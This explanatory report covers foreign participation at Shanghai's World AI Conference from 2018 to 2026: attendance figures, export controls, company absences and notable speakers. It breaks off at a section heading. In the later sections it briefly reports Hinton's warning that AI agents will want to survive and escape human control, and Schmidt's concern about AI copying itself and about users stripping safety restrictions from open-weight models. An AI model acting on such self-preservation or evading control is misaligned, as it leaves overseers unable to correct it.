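# Foreign participation at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai

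## What is WAIC, and what does it mean to take part?

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is an annual event that Chinese ministries and the Shanghai city government have held in Shanghai since 2018. It combines a trade fair, a large programme of talks, competitions and, since 2024, a diplomatic gathering called the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Foreign companies exhibit at the conference and sponsor it, foreign scientists and executives give speeches, and United Nations agencies and governments send delegations. Xi Jinping and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke at the opening of the ninth edition in July 2026.

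The mix of foreign participants has changed over those nine editions. In *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, Thome (2026) describes American representation as declining while the conference's international ambitions grew. Any such judgement depends on what counts as taking part, which at WAIC can range from a president giving a speech to a multinational's China office running an exhibition stand.

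### From trade fair to diplomatic meeting

Seven Chinese bodies sponsored the first edition, which ran from 17 to 19 September 2018. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter to 2018 World Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists them as the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency), the ministries of science and of industry, the internet regulator, two national academies and the city itself. The Foreign Ministry was not among them. The State Council, China's cabinet, had approved the plan, according to TechNode's *Shanghai announces AI World 2018* (2018).

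That fits the event's origins in industrial policy. Thome traces WAIC to the national AI plan of 2017, which set the goal of making China the world's main AI innovation centre by 2030. Shanghai's own action plan for 2019–2021 then called for using the conference to "organize and gather global innovation resources". Foreign companies were therefore wanted from the start as sources of investment and know-how. SHINE reported in *Smart money flows to a future for artificial intelligence* that Amazon, Microsoft and the chip designer ARM all announced new investment or strategies for China at the 2018 event. That year's event also involved some diplomacy. Li Qiang, then Shanghai's party secretary, read out a letter from Xi calling on all countries to cooperate on AI. Li returned as premier to open the 2024 and 2025 editions.

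By 2024 the Foreign Ministry was first in the list of hosts (Information Office of Shanghai Municipality, *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government*, 2024). The event also had a longer name, the "World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance", when Li opened it on 4 July 2024 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony of 2024 World AI*, 2024). The ministry did not call this the first High-Level Meeting, but it almost certainly was. Two days earlier, a ministry spokesperson had counted six previous World AI Conferences without mentioning an earlier High-Level Meeting (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). *WORLD-CLASS PLATFORM FOR AI COOPERATION AND EXCHANGE* (Yuan, 2025), a promotional history in China Daily, dates the change of name to 2024.

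The conference covered governance before 2024. Its report on the 2021 edition lists a governance forum among the ten most-watched sessions (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2021). In 2024 it added a meeting for officials. Sun Xiaobo, a Foreign Ministry director, said beforehand in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024) that a science ministry representative would chair it, and that government officials and leaders of international organisations would present their policy positions. The science minister chaired the 2025 meeting, according to *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, which took part. Each edition since 2024 has also produced a diplomatic text. The most institutionally significant is the July 2026 agreement by which 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation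 Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai.

Shanghai's vice-mayor, Chen Jie, called the 2026 edition "China's first high-level diplomatic event in the AI sector" (China Daily, *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note*, 2026). This seems to conflict with the High-Level Meetings of 2024 and 2025, but Chen was presumably referring to the heads of state and government.

The trade fair has also grown. By WAIC's own count, the exhibition covered 5,000 square metres in 2018 and 40,000 in 2021. In 2026 it passed 100,000, with 4,486 exhibits and 177 procurement delegations, and the organisers put intended purchases at 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion). A foreign company can therefore have good commercial reasons to attend without any interest in the diplomatic talks across town.

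### The ways of taking part

Speaking in person is the most visible form of participation, but its significance depends greatly on the event. The 2026 programme had 158 forums, pitch sessions for startups and one opening ceremony. Speakers at the opening share a stage with China's leaders. A mathematician speaking at a workshop makes no comparable gesture, but the organisers' total of speakers includes both. A video message gives the organisers a famous name for the programme, while the speaker avoids the journey, the photographs and the meetings with officials.

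Companies can also sponsor the conference as "partners". In 2021 it listed four tiers, starting with strategic partner and ending with elite partner. Sponsors pay to be associated with the event as a whole, which exhibitors may not want.

Exhibiting is an ordinary business activity, and often a local one. Unilever exhibited for the first time in 2025 to present a research platform whose development its Chinese laboratory had led, China Daily reported in *Nation's AI industry hailed as economic growth driver* (2025). That is weak evidence of a decision at Unilever's head office about relations with Beijing. Foreign exhibitors are also hard to count because the published categories don't separate them out. In 2021 the organisers classed 16 of 324 exhibitors as coming from outside the mainland, a category that normally includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan and may leave out the Chinese subsidiaries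 of foreign firms. In 2024 the city announced that more than half of the exhibitors came from outside the city or outside the country, a figure that combines companies from elsewhere in China with foreign ones.

Outside bodies often run the side forums themselves. Yuan names the World Meteorological Organization, UNESCO and Canada's Fields Institute, a mathematics centre, among the organisers in 2025. Ministers attend these forums too. Cameroon's telecommunications minister opened one in 2026 by demanding that the Global South stop being "a passive consumer of foreign technologies", according to the Fudan Development Institute, part of a Shanghai university. Private meetings are much less well documented. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) mentions dozens of bilateral and multilateral exchanges and business talks but does not list who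 met whom.

An official delegate, finally, speaks for an institution. When WIPO's deputy director general, Wang Binying, addressed the High-Level Meeting in 2025, she set out the agency's position and its wish to work with China. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate in physics, spoke only for himself when he warned the same edition about AI escaping human control. The distinction is less clear for people who hold, or once held, a post at a well-known company. Two days before the 2024 edition opened, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Preparations for World AI Conference in final stages* (2024) reported that Chris Meserole had "confirmed his attendance". Meserole was head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The notice is evidence that he planned to attend, but not that he did. Even if he had spoken, he would have done so as head of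 the Forum, which would not have made OpenAI a participant.

### Why "attended" can mislead: the 2020 edition

During the pandemic, WAIC became what its organisers called a cloud summit. Xinhua's *Shanghai hosts online summit on artificial intelligence* (2020), published on the second day of the event, reported that about 3,000 participants were expected online and about 200 guests in person.

Elon Musk was one of those who appeared by video. In the transcript that the World Robot Conference published as *马斯克:今年搞定L5级自动驾驶基本功能* (2020), the host first says that Musk cannot be in Shanghai. Musk replies that "it is great to be here again", then immediately says he looks forward to attending in person. Quoted alone, his first remark would wrongly suggest that he was in Shanghai.

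The closing reports do not show how many people attended in person. Kankanews (2020), a Shanghai news site, counted seven winners of the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), 62 academicians and about 500 representatives of universities and business, without separating those present from those on video. Rednet (2020) wrote that more than 500 experts and executives "attended". If the forecast of 200 in-person guests was about right, at least 300 of them were not there in person.

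Sources also disagree about whether WAIC 2020 had a physical exhibition. Rednet described physical displays running alongside online ones. Xinmin Weekly (2020) reported only a virtual hall, where more than 150 companies showed their work and a data-storage glass from Microsoft was among the highlights. Xinmin Weekly is probably right, because the organisers' table of exhibitor numbers omits 2020, so Microsoft apparently exhibited only online that year.

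### What the attendance figures count

The table compares figures for the first edition and the two most recent. It gives each number where official or state-media accounts of the same edition disagree.

| | 2018 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers and invited guests | 335 "top scientists and business executives" | over 1,200; over 1,500; or more than 1,572 | 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign guest speakers |
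| Origin | nearly 40 countries and regions | over 30, over 40 or 73 countries and regions | official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations |
| High-Level Meeting | none yet | over 40 countries and international organisations | about 80 countries and international organisations |
| Exhibitors | 142 or 146 | over 800 | 1,117 |
| Visitors | 40,000 or 72,000 | over 350,000 | over 400,000 |

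SHINE reported 335 scientists and executives, 146 exhibitors and 40,000 visitors for 2018, without saying who counted them. The lower exhibitor figure comes from the organisers' 2021 report. The figure of 72,000 comes from Yuan, who calls these people "guests", though elsewhere in the article that word refers only to invited speakers and dignitaries.

The figures in the 2025 column are the hardest to reconcile. At a press conference on 10 July, a city official said that more than 1,200 guests from over 30 countries and regions would attend, as Qian (2025) reported in *Top Scientists, Nobel Laureates to Gather in Shanghai for World AI Summit*. On the opening day, Wang (2025) repeated those numbers as actual attendance in *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference*. WIPO also gives 1,200 guests, but from over 40 countries and regions. At the close, Xinhua's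 *Bridging global intelligence divide* (2025) raised the number of guests to 1,500 but kept the number of countries at over 30, while Yuan had already reported more than 1,572 guests from 73 countries and regions.

The choice of figure affects the apparent trend. The 1,568 experts of 2026 are about 30 per cent more than 1,200 guests, but slightly fewer than 1,572. The country counts are even more misleading. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024) reported 1,300 "influential figures" from over 50 countries, so a careless reader could mistake the "over 30" countries of 2025 for evidence of a boycott.

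The categories also changed between years, so the figures do not form one series and should not be read as a trend. The 2018 figure counted the countries and regions that experts, scholars and entrepreneurs came from, so a single professor could put a country on the list. The 2026 figure counted official representation, but its total of 102 includes both states and international organisations, so it does not show how many governments were represented. Only about 80 of the 102 sent high-level representatives to the High-Level Meeting itself. The city did not break down the 432 foreign guest speakers, a little over a quarter of the experts, by nationality or employer, or separate those who flew in from those who already live and work in China.

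Nearly all of these totals also come from the host city, the ministries and state media, which all have an interest in reporting a record every year. Outside writers mostly have to reuse them. Thome, for example, uses WAIC's numbers to report that the online audience grew from 253 million in 2020 to over 2 billion in 2024. The event has almost certainly grown a great deal since 2018, because floor space and exhibitor counts rise together in every account. But the totals don't show how many Americans attended in a given year or who sent them, so finding that out requires checking participants name by name.

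### US–China technology relations, 2018–2025

Technology relations between the United States and China have worsened throughout WAIC's existence. Shanghai presented the new conference to the press on 4 July 2018. Two days later, the first American tariffs of the trade dispute took effect on $34 billion of Chinese goods. They followed a US investigation into how China obtains foreign technology. On 17 September, the day the first WAIC opened, President Trump announced tariffs on another $200 billion.

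Export controls are government limits on selling listed technology abroad. Unlike tariffs, which make trade more expensive, they can stop it. The US Commerce Department's Entity List, for example, names foreign organisations to which American firms may not sell controlled goods without a licence. The rules do not prevent a listed Chinese company from exhibiting at a fair, or an American company from exhibiting at the same one. But they cover some technical information as well as hardware, so a company's lawyers may care about what its engineers demonstrate or discuss there.

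In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the list. On 7 October 2019, less than six weeks after that year's WAIC, it added 28 more Chinese organisations, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek, citing human rights abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. These companies were, or soon became, regular participants at WAIC. Huawei and SenseTime had signed agreements at the first edition, and iFlytek had hosted one of its competitions. According to Qian, Huawei and SenseTime were still exhibiting in 2025, alongside Google and Amazon's cloud business.

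On 7 October 2022 the department extended its restrictions from individual companies to a whole class of technology. New rules restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models and the equipment to make them, and limited the help Americans could give to advanced chip production there. The department tightened the rules in October 2023, after Nvidia had designed slower chips to stay within the limits, and again in December 2024, when it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and added 140 more names to the Entity List.

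In 2025 the US first tightened and then loosened its limits on chip sales to China. In April it began requiring a licence to export the H20, the chip Nvidia had built for the Chinese market. In mid-July, less than two weeks before that year's WAIC, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government.

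## Which American companies take part, and why are OpenAI and Anthropic missing?

American companies that sell chips, cloud services, phones or cars in China have kept coming to WAIC, although the three that sponsored it in 2019 had stopped sponsoring it by 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have apparently never taken part. Neither company seems to have explained why in public, so any account of their reasons has to start from their general statements about China.

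### The invitations of 2018

Two months before the first conference, Chen Mingbo, the head of Shanghai's economy and informatization commission, toured Silicon Valley from 17 to 20 July 2018. He delivered formal invitations to the leaders of Google, Intel, Tesla, ARM, Synopsys, Applied Materials and the self-driving start-up Pony.ai. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2018) reported "positive responses" and said his team had also pressed the companies to invest in Shanghai. The invitations to Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and Applied Materials, which sells chipmaking equipment, now look surprising because Washington later restricted exports of both kinds of product to China.

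Google, Amazon and Microsoft sent senior people that September. The South China Morning Post's *China urges AI elites to unite in 'global village'* names Jay Yagnik, a vice-president of Google, Swami Sivasubramanian, a vice-president of Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business), and Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI and research group.

The American companies' motives were mostly commercial. Cadell (2018), in *U.S. tech giants eye AI key to unlock China push*, described AI as an easier way into a market that had been closing. China blocked Google's search engine, Amazon had been forced to step back from its cloud business there, and the rules on content and data were getting stricter. The companies wanted Chinese data and had talent that China wanted. Google promoted its China-focused AI tools at its own packed event. Cadell doubted that any of this would work, and saw little sign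 that AI projects would open other parts of the market.

The research centres were the most concrete result. According to Xinhua's *International tech giants to establish AI centers in Shanghai* (2018), the AWS institute was to be the company's first in the Asia-Pacific region and would work on language processing centred on Mandarin and on open-source tools for Chinese customers. Microsoft announced a Shanghai branch of Microsoft Research Asia and a second centre, run with the local company INESA, to turn research into products.

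Amazon's Shanghai AI laboratory lasted seven years. On 22 July 2025, four days before that year's WAIC opened, Wang Minjie, a scientist there, wrote on WeChat that Amazon was dissolving it because of "strategic adjustments between China and the United States", according to Caixin Global's *Amazon to Shut Down Shanghai AI Lab Amid Strategic Shift* (2025). An Amazon spokesman instead described a "difficult business decision" to cut roles in particular AWS teams, according to AFP's *Amazon shuts down Shanghai AI lab, says source* (2025). The company had explained wider job cuts in similar terms a week earlier. The employee's political explanation and the company's commercial one could both be true.

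The laboratory doesn't seem to have failed. TrendForce, citing Wang's account in Chinese media, says it developed the Deep Graph Library, a tool for neural networks that reportedly earned Amazon's shopping business nearly $1 billion. Wang was estimating the value of his own laboratory's work, so the figure is probably generous. AFP adds that Microsoft and IBM had also cut back research in China. But these companies could close laboratories and still want Chinese customers. AWS, for example, had a stand at WAIC that same week.

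### Sponsors and exhibitors

In 2019 IBM, Microsoft and AWS were strategic partners, the top tier of sponsorship. By 2023 the only American sponsor was the mobile chip designer Qualcomm, an "elite partner", according to Silicon UK's *US Firms Keep Low Profile At Shanghai AI Conference*. Silicon UK ranks that tier just below strategic partner, but the organisers' 2021 list ranks it lower. Huawei and SenseTime, both under US sanctions, were among the top sponsors in 2023. An American company might well not want its logo next to theirs, though this is an inference.

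The South China Morning Post newsletter *Global Impact* described Qualcomm as the only foreign sponsor and took this as a sign of "just how strained things have become" for American technology companies in China. None of those companies is on record as saying so. German, French and Japanese companies had less to fear from Washington, yet none of them sponsored the event either. American technology companies were also cutting costs heavily in 2023. Politics probably played a part, but the sponsorship record doesn't show how much was due to tighter budgets instead.

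Attendance held up much better. Quin, in *China's biggest AI conference kicks off this week*, reported that four large American companies would attend in 2023 without sponsoring the event. CEO Insights Asia's *China impresses U.S. tech giants at Shanghai AI expo* covers attendance in 2022, Asia Times covers 2024, and Zhu (2025), in *WAIC 2025 exhibition draws massive crowds*, covers 2025. Coverage of 2026 is limited to scattered mentions in Peng, Ning and colleagues' *Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China's AI Sector* (2026) and Lin-gang Special Area's *Lin-gang companies showcase latest innovations at WAIC*.

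| Edition | American companies reported as taking part | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AMD, Apple, GE HealthCare, Meta, Qualcomm (by video) | CEO Insights Asia |
| 2023 | Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Tesla; Qualcomm as sponsor | Quin; Silicon UK |
| 2024 | AWS, Dell, GE, GM, Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Tesla | Asia Times |
| 2025 | AWS, Cisco, Google, Tesla | Zhu |
| 2026 | Insilico Medicine; Qualcomm technology shown by its Chinese partner ThunderSoft | Peng and colleagues; Lin-gang Special Area |

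These lists give only examples, so Microsoft may well have been there in 2025 even though Zhu doesn't mention it. The short entry for 2026 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Peng and colleagues reported the views of nearly 30 business leaders at the opening, and the only company they describe as American is Insilico, which develops drugs. China Daily's *Event serves as innovation platform* (2026) names Siemens, ABB, Schneider Electric and Carl Zeiss, all European, as examples of multinational exhibitors. A year earlier, Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2025 to showcase global AI innovation in Shanghai* (2025) named Google and Amazon first in its description of the main technology hall. Either the big American companies stayed away in 2026, or they came and Chinese media no longer gave them much attention. Thome's judgement that American representation has declined supports the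 first explanation, but it doesn't show whether any particular company attended.

The companies that do attend have commercial reasons. Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, promised China comprehensive technology and solutions in his 2022 video address. CEO Insights Asia estimated that China accounted for roughly two-thirds of Qualcomm's sales the year before, largely because many of Qualcomm's phone-making customers manufacture there. The share was just under 30 per cent for AMD and Intel.

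Meta's reason for attending is less obvious, because China blocks Facebook. Jayne Leung, its head of Greater China, explained it at the same edition: "We will help connect Chinese companies to foreign consumers." Chinese exporters buy advertising to reach customers abroad, and a trade fair in Shanghai is a good place to meet them. Zhu describes American exhibitors at the 2025 conference also courting Chinese companies that wanted to expand abroad. Apple may have a further reason to keep up its contacts. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues mention an allegation, only partly corroborated, that Apple uses Alibaba's Qwen models in its own AI features.

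European industrial firms come for similar reasons. At the 2026 conference, Siemens demonstrated for the first time an AI agent that plans and carries out automation work in factories. Xiao Song, the head of Siemens China, told China Daily that China's varied industry and openness to new technology gave it an edge in industrial AI. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, used the 2025 conference to publish a report on powering data centres. Most products like these have little to do with the advanced chips that Washington restricts, so these companies face less political risk than Qualcomm.

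Foreign exhibitors are scarce at Chinese technology fairs. At a comparable AI fair in Tianjin, the South China Morning Post counted about 20 foreign firms among 550 exhibitors, or 4 per cent. WAIC reported that about 5 per cent of its exhibitors in 2021 came from outside mainland China.

### The frontier labs

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Five American-owned ones matter here, and their records differ.

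According to Quin, **OpenAI** was the most conspicuous absentee in 2023, when ChatGPT was the industry's main topic. There is no public sign that it has sent a speaker or set up a stand at any edition.

**Anthropic** isn't known to have taken part in WAIC either, but it has sent someone to at least one Chinese-organised event. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, lists representatives of Anthropic and xAI among the guests at a session it chaired on 9 December 2023. The session was part of a governance forum that Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology organised, so Anthropic can't have had a blanket rule against such meetings at the time.

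**xAI** has not appeared under its own name. Its founder, Elon Musk, has spoken at WAIC, but as the head of Tesla. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI who runs the Center for AI Safety, signed a statement at a scientists' dialogue in Shanghai that ended the day before WAIC 2025 opened, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The statement called for safety assurances from frontier developers and for red lines that outsiders could verify.

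**Google DeepMind** is harder to classify because its parent company has exhibited repeatedly, but there is no record of a speaker or stand from DeepMind itself. At the 2026 conference, Paul Triolo, an American analyst, told a panel about a proposal by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for an industry body that would regulate itself.

**Meta** is the clear exception, even without counting Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until 2025. Leung officially represented the company in 2022. But she was there to sell advertising, and it was not until February 2023 that Meta released Llama, the model family that led most people to consider it a frontier lab.

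These findings are more reliable for company stands and keynote speeches than for smaller talks, because an engineer from any of these companies could have sat on a panel at one of the many side forums without a journalist noticing.

The labs do not avoid international meetings in general. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that France invited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, belongs to a commission of heads of state and company executives that the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch on 2 July. A lack of interest in governance therefore doesn't explain much of the labs' absence from the Shanghai conference.

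### Stated policies and inferred reasons

What the labs have stated are their policies on China. The step from those policies to WAIC is an inference in every case below.

The most persuasive explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic have almost nothing to sell at the conference. OpenAI leaves mainland China off its list of supported countries, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers there from connecting to its models. Anthropic went further in September 2025, announcing in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* that it would refuse any company more than half owned by firms from places such as China, wherever that company operates. It cited legal, regulatory and security risks, including the possibility that Beijing could compel companies to share data. Meta and Google do business with China by selling to Chinese companies that are expanding abroad, but Anthropic's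 ownership rule excludes most of those customers.

Export controls are a weaker explanation, because a researcher can generally present published work in Shanghai without a licence. DW notes that a US framework extended controls to some model weights (a model's trained parameters) in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. The risk may have looked greater in 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). WAIC opened sixteen days later. That experience would have given Anthropic good reason to be careful about Shanghai, though it can't explain the earlier years.

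The dispute over copying has the same timing problem. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models, which means training their own models on Claude's outputs. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed over 3.4 million of those to Moonshot. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that Beijing calls such accusations "groundless".

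Moonshot then released a new model, Kimi K3, to coincide with WAIC 2026. The company said its 2.8 trillion parameters would make it the largest open-source model in the world. In DigiChina's *Forum*, the researcher Samm Sacks writes that the announcement "sparked a firestorm among U.S. policymakers". She was surprised to find Moonshot's stand rather bare, with free usage credits for visitors who followed the company on social media. Anthropic made its accusation in February, before K3 was released, so it is not evidence about how Moonshot trained the model. Still, any Anthropic staff in the hall would have been a few stands away from a company they had accused of fraud. That may have been a reason to stay away in 2026, but it can't explain why OpenAI was already missing in 2023.

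The risk of political criticism at home is the least documented reason, though a plausible one, particularly for Anthropic. In a report on competition with China, published on 14 May 2026 and summarised by Fudan University, Anthropic argued that Chinese labs could use loopholes in export controls, computing power abroad and distillation to come within a few months of American models. At WAIC two months later, the main grievance Graylin and colleagues heard from Chinese contacts was export controls and the Entity List. If Anthropic had attended, American politicians would probably have pointed out that its hosts wanted the opposite of what it was asking for in Washington. OpenAI might expect similar criticism, but neither company has given this as a reason.

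Bad relations between the American and Chinese governments are not enough by themselves to keep an American company away. Tesla, Qualcomm and AWS are subject to the same U.S. government as OpenAI and Anthropic, and they have kept taking part. Tesla's Shanghai factory is central to its worldwide supply of cars. A Chinese securities analyst told CEO Insights Asia that American companies need the Chinese market "as long as it doesn't violate U.S. rules". Google is the most useful comparison because it trains frontier models and does not offer its Gemini assistant in mainland China, yet it was still exhibiting in 2025. It has advertising and cloud services to sell to Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic might well have a stand too if they had customers like that, but the security concerns behind Anthropic's sales policy are themselves part of the rivalry between the two countries.

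## What have Elon Musk, Eric Schmidt and Western scientists done there?

Elon Musk has spoken at three editions of WAIC, in person in 2019 and by video in 2020 and 2023. The other famous Western speakers have mostly been academics or retired officials and executives, such as Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt. Musk had a business interest in China, where Tesla sells cars. Kissinger and Schmidt talked about relations between the US and China, and several of the scientists warned about AI that people can't control.

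### Elon Musk's three appearances

In August 2019 Musk debated Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, at the opening ceremony. Ma expected AI to help people understand themselves and to cut the working week to 12 hours. Musk thought most people underestimated AI. He argued that computers were overtaking humans at one intellectual task after another and that "soon we will be far surpassed in every single way". According to TechNode, he compared people's future relationship with AI to chimpanzees' relationship with humans.

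Tesla was still building its Shanghai factory then, but the factory was making cars by the time Musk next appeared, in July 2020. The transcript from the World Robot Conference reads like a live interview, but Brown's *Elon Musk's worldview on A.I. explained in 6 minutes* describes a pre-recorded message. Musk used it partly to recruit. He said Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, worked less well in China than in California because most of its engineers were in America, so the company was hiring a team in China to do original engineering there. He also said Tesla was "very close to level five autonomy", meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere without human help, and would finish the basic functions that year. He expected regulators to insist that such cars be safer than human drivers, but he didn't know how much safer, or how much data it would take to convince them. He did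 not warn about superhuman AI this time.

Musk addressed the 2023 conference in an eight-minute video. He said China would be "great at anything it puts its mind into", including AI, according to Qu and Cao's *Elon Musk says he has faith in China's ability to develop AI* (2023). He predicted that robots might one day outnumber people, and called this a profound change that needed care. He also told the audience that they were living through the most critical period for human civilisation, because machines were gaining computing power much faster than living things, according to Huanqiu's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023). He again forecast full self-driving by the end of the year, though he called this speculation (TechNode, 2023). Tesla missed both the 2020 and the 2023 deadlines.

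Musk said nothing in the video about American chip controls, which Qu and Cao described as hobbling China's AI development. He had good reason to avoid the subject because he needed the goodwill of both governments. A news-agency caption on TEGNA called the video his "latest effort to maintain close links to China", after a May 2023 visit in which he met the foreign minister. Tesla depended on its Shanghai factory and needed Chinese approval to offer its more advanced driver assistance in China. The industry ministry, one of WAIC's hosts, also approves new vehicles for sale. A commercial motive is therefore very likely, although Musk has not stated one. However, his bleak performance in 2019 shows that he wasn't there only to please his hosts.

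Thome writes that Musk remained a high-level participant until 2025, but reports from the time don't support this. Chinese Academy of Engineering's *2021 World Artificial Intelligence Conference Held in Shanghai* (2021) does not list him among the keynote speakers, though the list isn't conclusive because it also omits Kissinger, who did appear. That September, Musk sent a video to the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which is easy to confuse with the Shanghai event, according to Tesla North's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk's Speech at 2021 World Internet Conference in China* (2021). Ren (2022), in *[In Photos] World AI Conference Opens in Shanghai*, does not mention him at the 2022 opening. Quartz (2024) reported that Tesla was showing its Optimus robot behind glass in 2024, and quoted Musk only from a shareholders' meeting the month before. There is no report of a speech by him in 2025 or 2026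 either.

Journalists rarely overlook Musk, so he was almost certainly absent in all five of those years. The mistake probably came from Tesla's stand at the conference. He doesn't seem to have explained why he stopped attending, but he may no longer have needed the conference to reach Chinese leaders. In April 2024 he flew to Beijing and met Premier Li Qiang.

### Kissinger and Schmidt

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, spoke at the conference on 8 July 2021. Walsh (2021), in *China, U.S. Should Avoid Trying to Monopolize Tech, Kissinger Says*, reported his main argument that neither China nor the United States should seek a monopoly in AI or other technology, and that the two could develop it safely only "if both sides agree on some limitations". He spoke with Harry Shum, the former head of Microsoft's AI group, and Joshua Cooper Ramo of Kissinger's consulting firm, according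 to Yicai's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation in the Age of AI* (2023). Kissinger was 98 and China was almost closed to foreign visitors, so he must have appeared by video. The South China Morning Post covered another video about AI, which he sent to a separate event, a Shanghai finance forum called the Bund Summit.

Shum's onstage conversations became a regular feature of the opening ceremony. His guests were the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau in 2022 and Saifur Rahman, the president of the engineers' association IEEE, in 2023. Yicai calls them "old friends", which suggests that some famous people came to WAIC through personal connections as much as official invitations.

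Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, was Shum's guest in 2025. He had written a book on AI with Kissinger and Craig Mundie, another former Microsoft executive, and his argument for cooperation drew heavily on Kissinger's ideas. He said that countries can reach agreements when they have common goals, and that China and the United States had built diplomatic relations from nothing. China Daily's *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025) reports that he wanted the two sides to meet and decide whether AI may control weapons, copy itself or learn on its own. He thought they could do this and still compete. Google, Microsoft and Apple had competed hard in his day, and he believed the whole industry had benefited.

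According to the conference's own account (WAIC, 2025), Schmidt saw the lack of enforceable safeguards as the basic flaw in AI governance. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. He warned that users can remove these models' safety restrictions, but he opposed giving up on openness. Concordia AI, whose staff attended the ceremony, reports that he also proposed personnel exchanges and talks on preventing proliferation.

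Schmidt's appearance was striking because he had chaired the US National Security Commission on AI, which in 2021 urged the government to keep American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's. A country can try to stay ahead of a rival and still negotiate limits with it, but Chinese officials could reasonably have asked which of the two he considered more important. He had no government post in 2025, so he could offer them only his opinion.

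### Hinton, Bengio and other scientists

Scientists spoke at WAIC well before AI safety was a main topic there. The keynote speakers in 2021 included Joseph Sifakis, a Turing Award winner, and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, an Oxford professor who studies internet governance. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke with Yu Kai, the founder of the Chinese chip company Horizon Robotics. Huanqiu doesn't make clear whether LeCun was in Shanghai. LeCun argued that open source was the only way to make AI platforms safe and useful. Meta released its open-weight model Llama 2 twelve days later, so his argument also served his employer's interests.

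The best-known scientific guest is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. He attended in person in 2025, apparently on his first visit to China. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) shows him on stage with Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute.

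Hinton argued in his keynote that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them, as Jin and Qian (2025) reported in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. He compared AI to a tiger cub, which makes a cute pet but becomes dangerous when it grows up. He did not expect governments to cooperate on every dangerous use of AI, but he thought they would cooperate on keeping it under human control, presumably because no government wants to lose that control.

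He also argued, in a remark quoted by Wang, that the methods for training a benevolent AI "may be moderately independent" of the methods for making AI smarter. If so, countries could share how they make AI benevolent without revealing how they make it smarter, and American and Chinese laboratories could work together on safety while competing on everything else.

Hinton's argument depends largely on whether safety work can be separated from work on capabilities. Paul Triolo, who attended in 2025 and 2026, points out in the collection by Graylin and colleagues that researchers evaluating an advanced model need its training checkpoints, internal activations and architectural details, not just its answers to questions. A company would be unlikely to show those to a foreign competitor. Hinton was talking about training methods, which are easier to share than access to a model, and he said only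 that the two were "moderately" separable. But cooperation on testing would probably be harder than his argument suggests.

Bengio gave a keynote in 2025 too, but he may not have travelled to Shanghai. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University joined a panel at the main forum with Mundie, Zhou and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. David Patterson, an American computer scientist and another Turing Award winner, took part in a separate session on safety.

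### Safety forums and closed meetings

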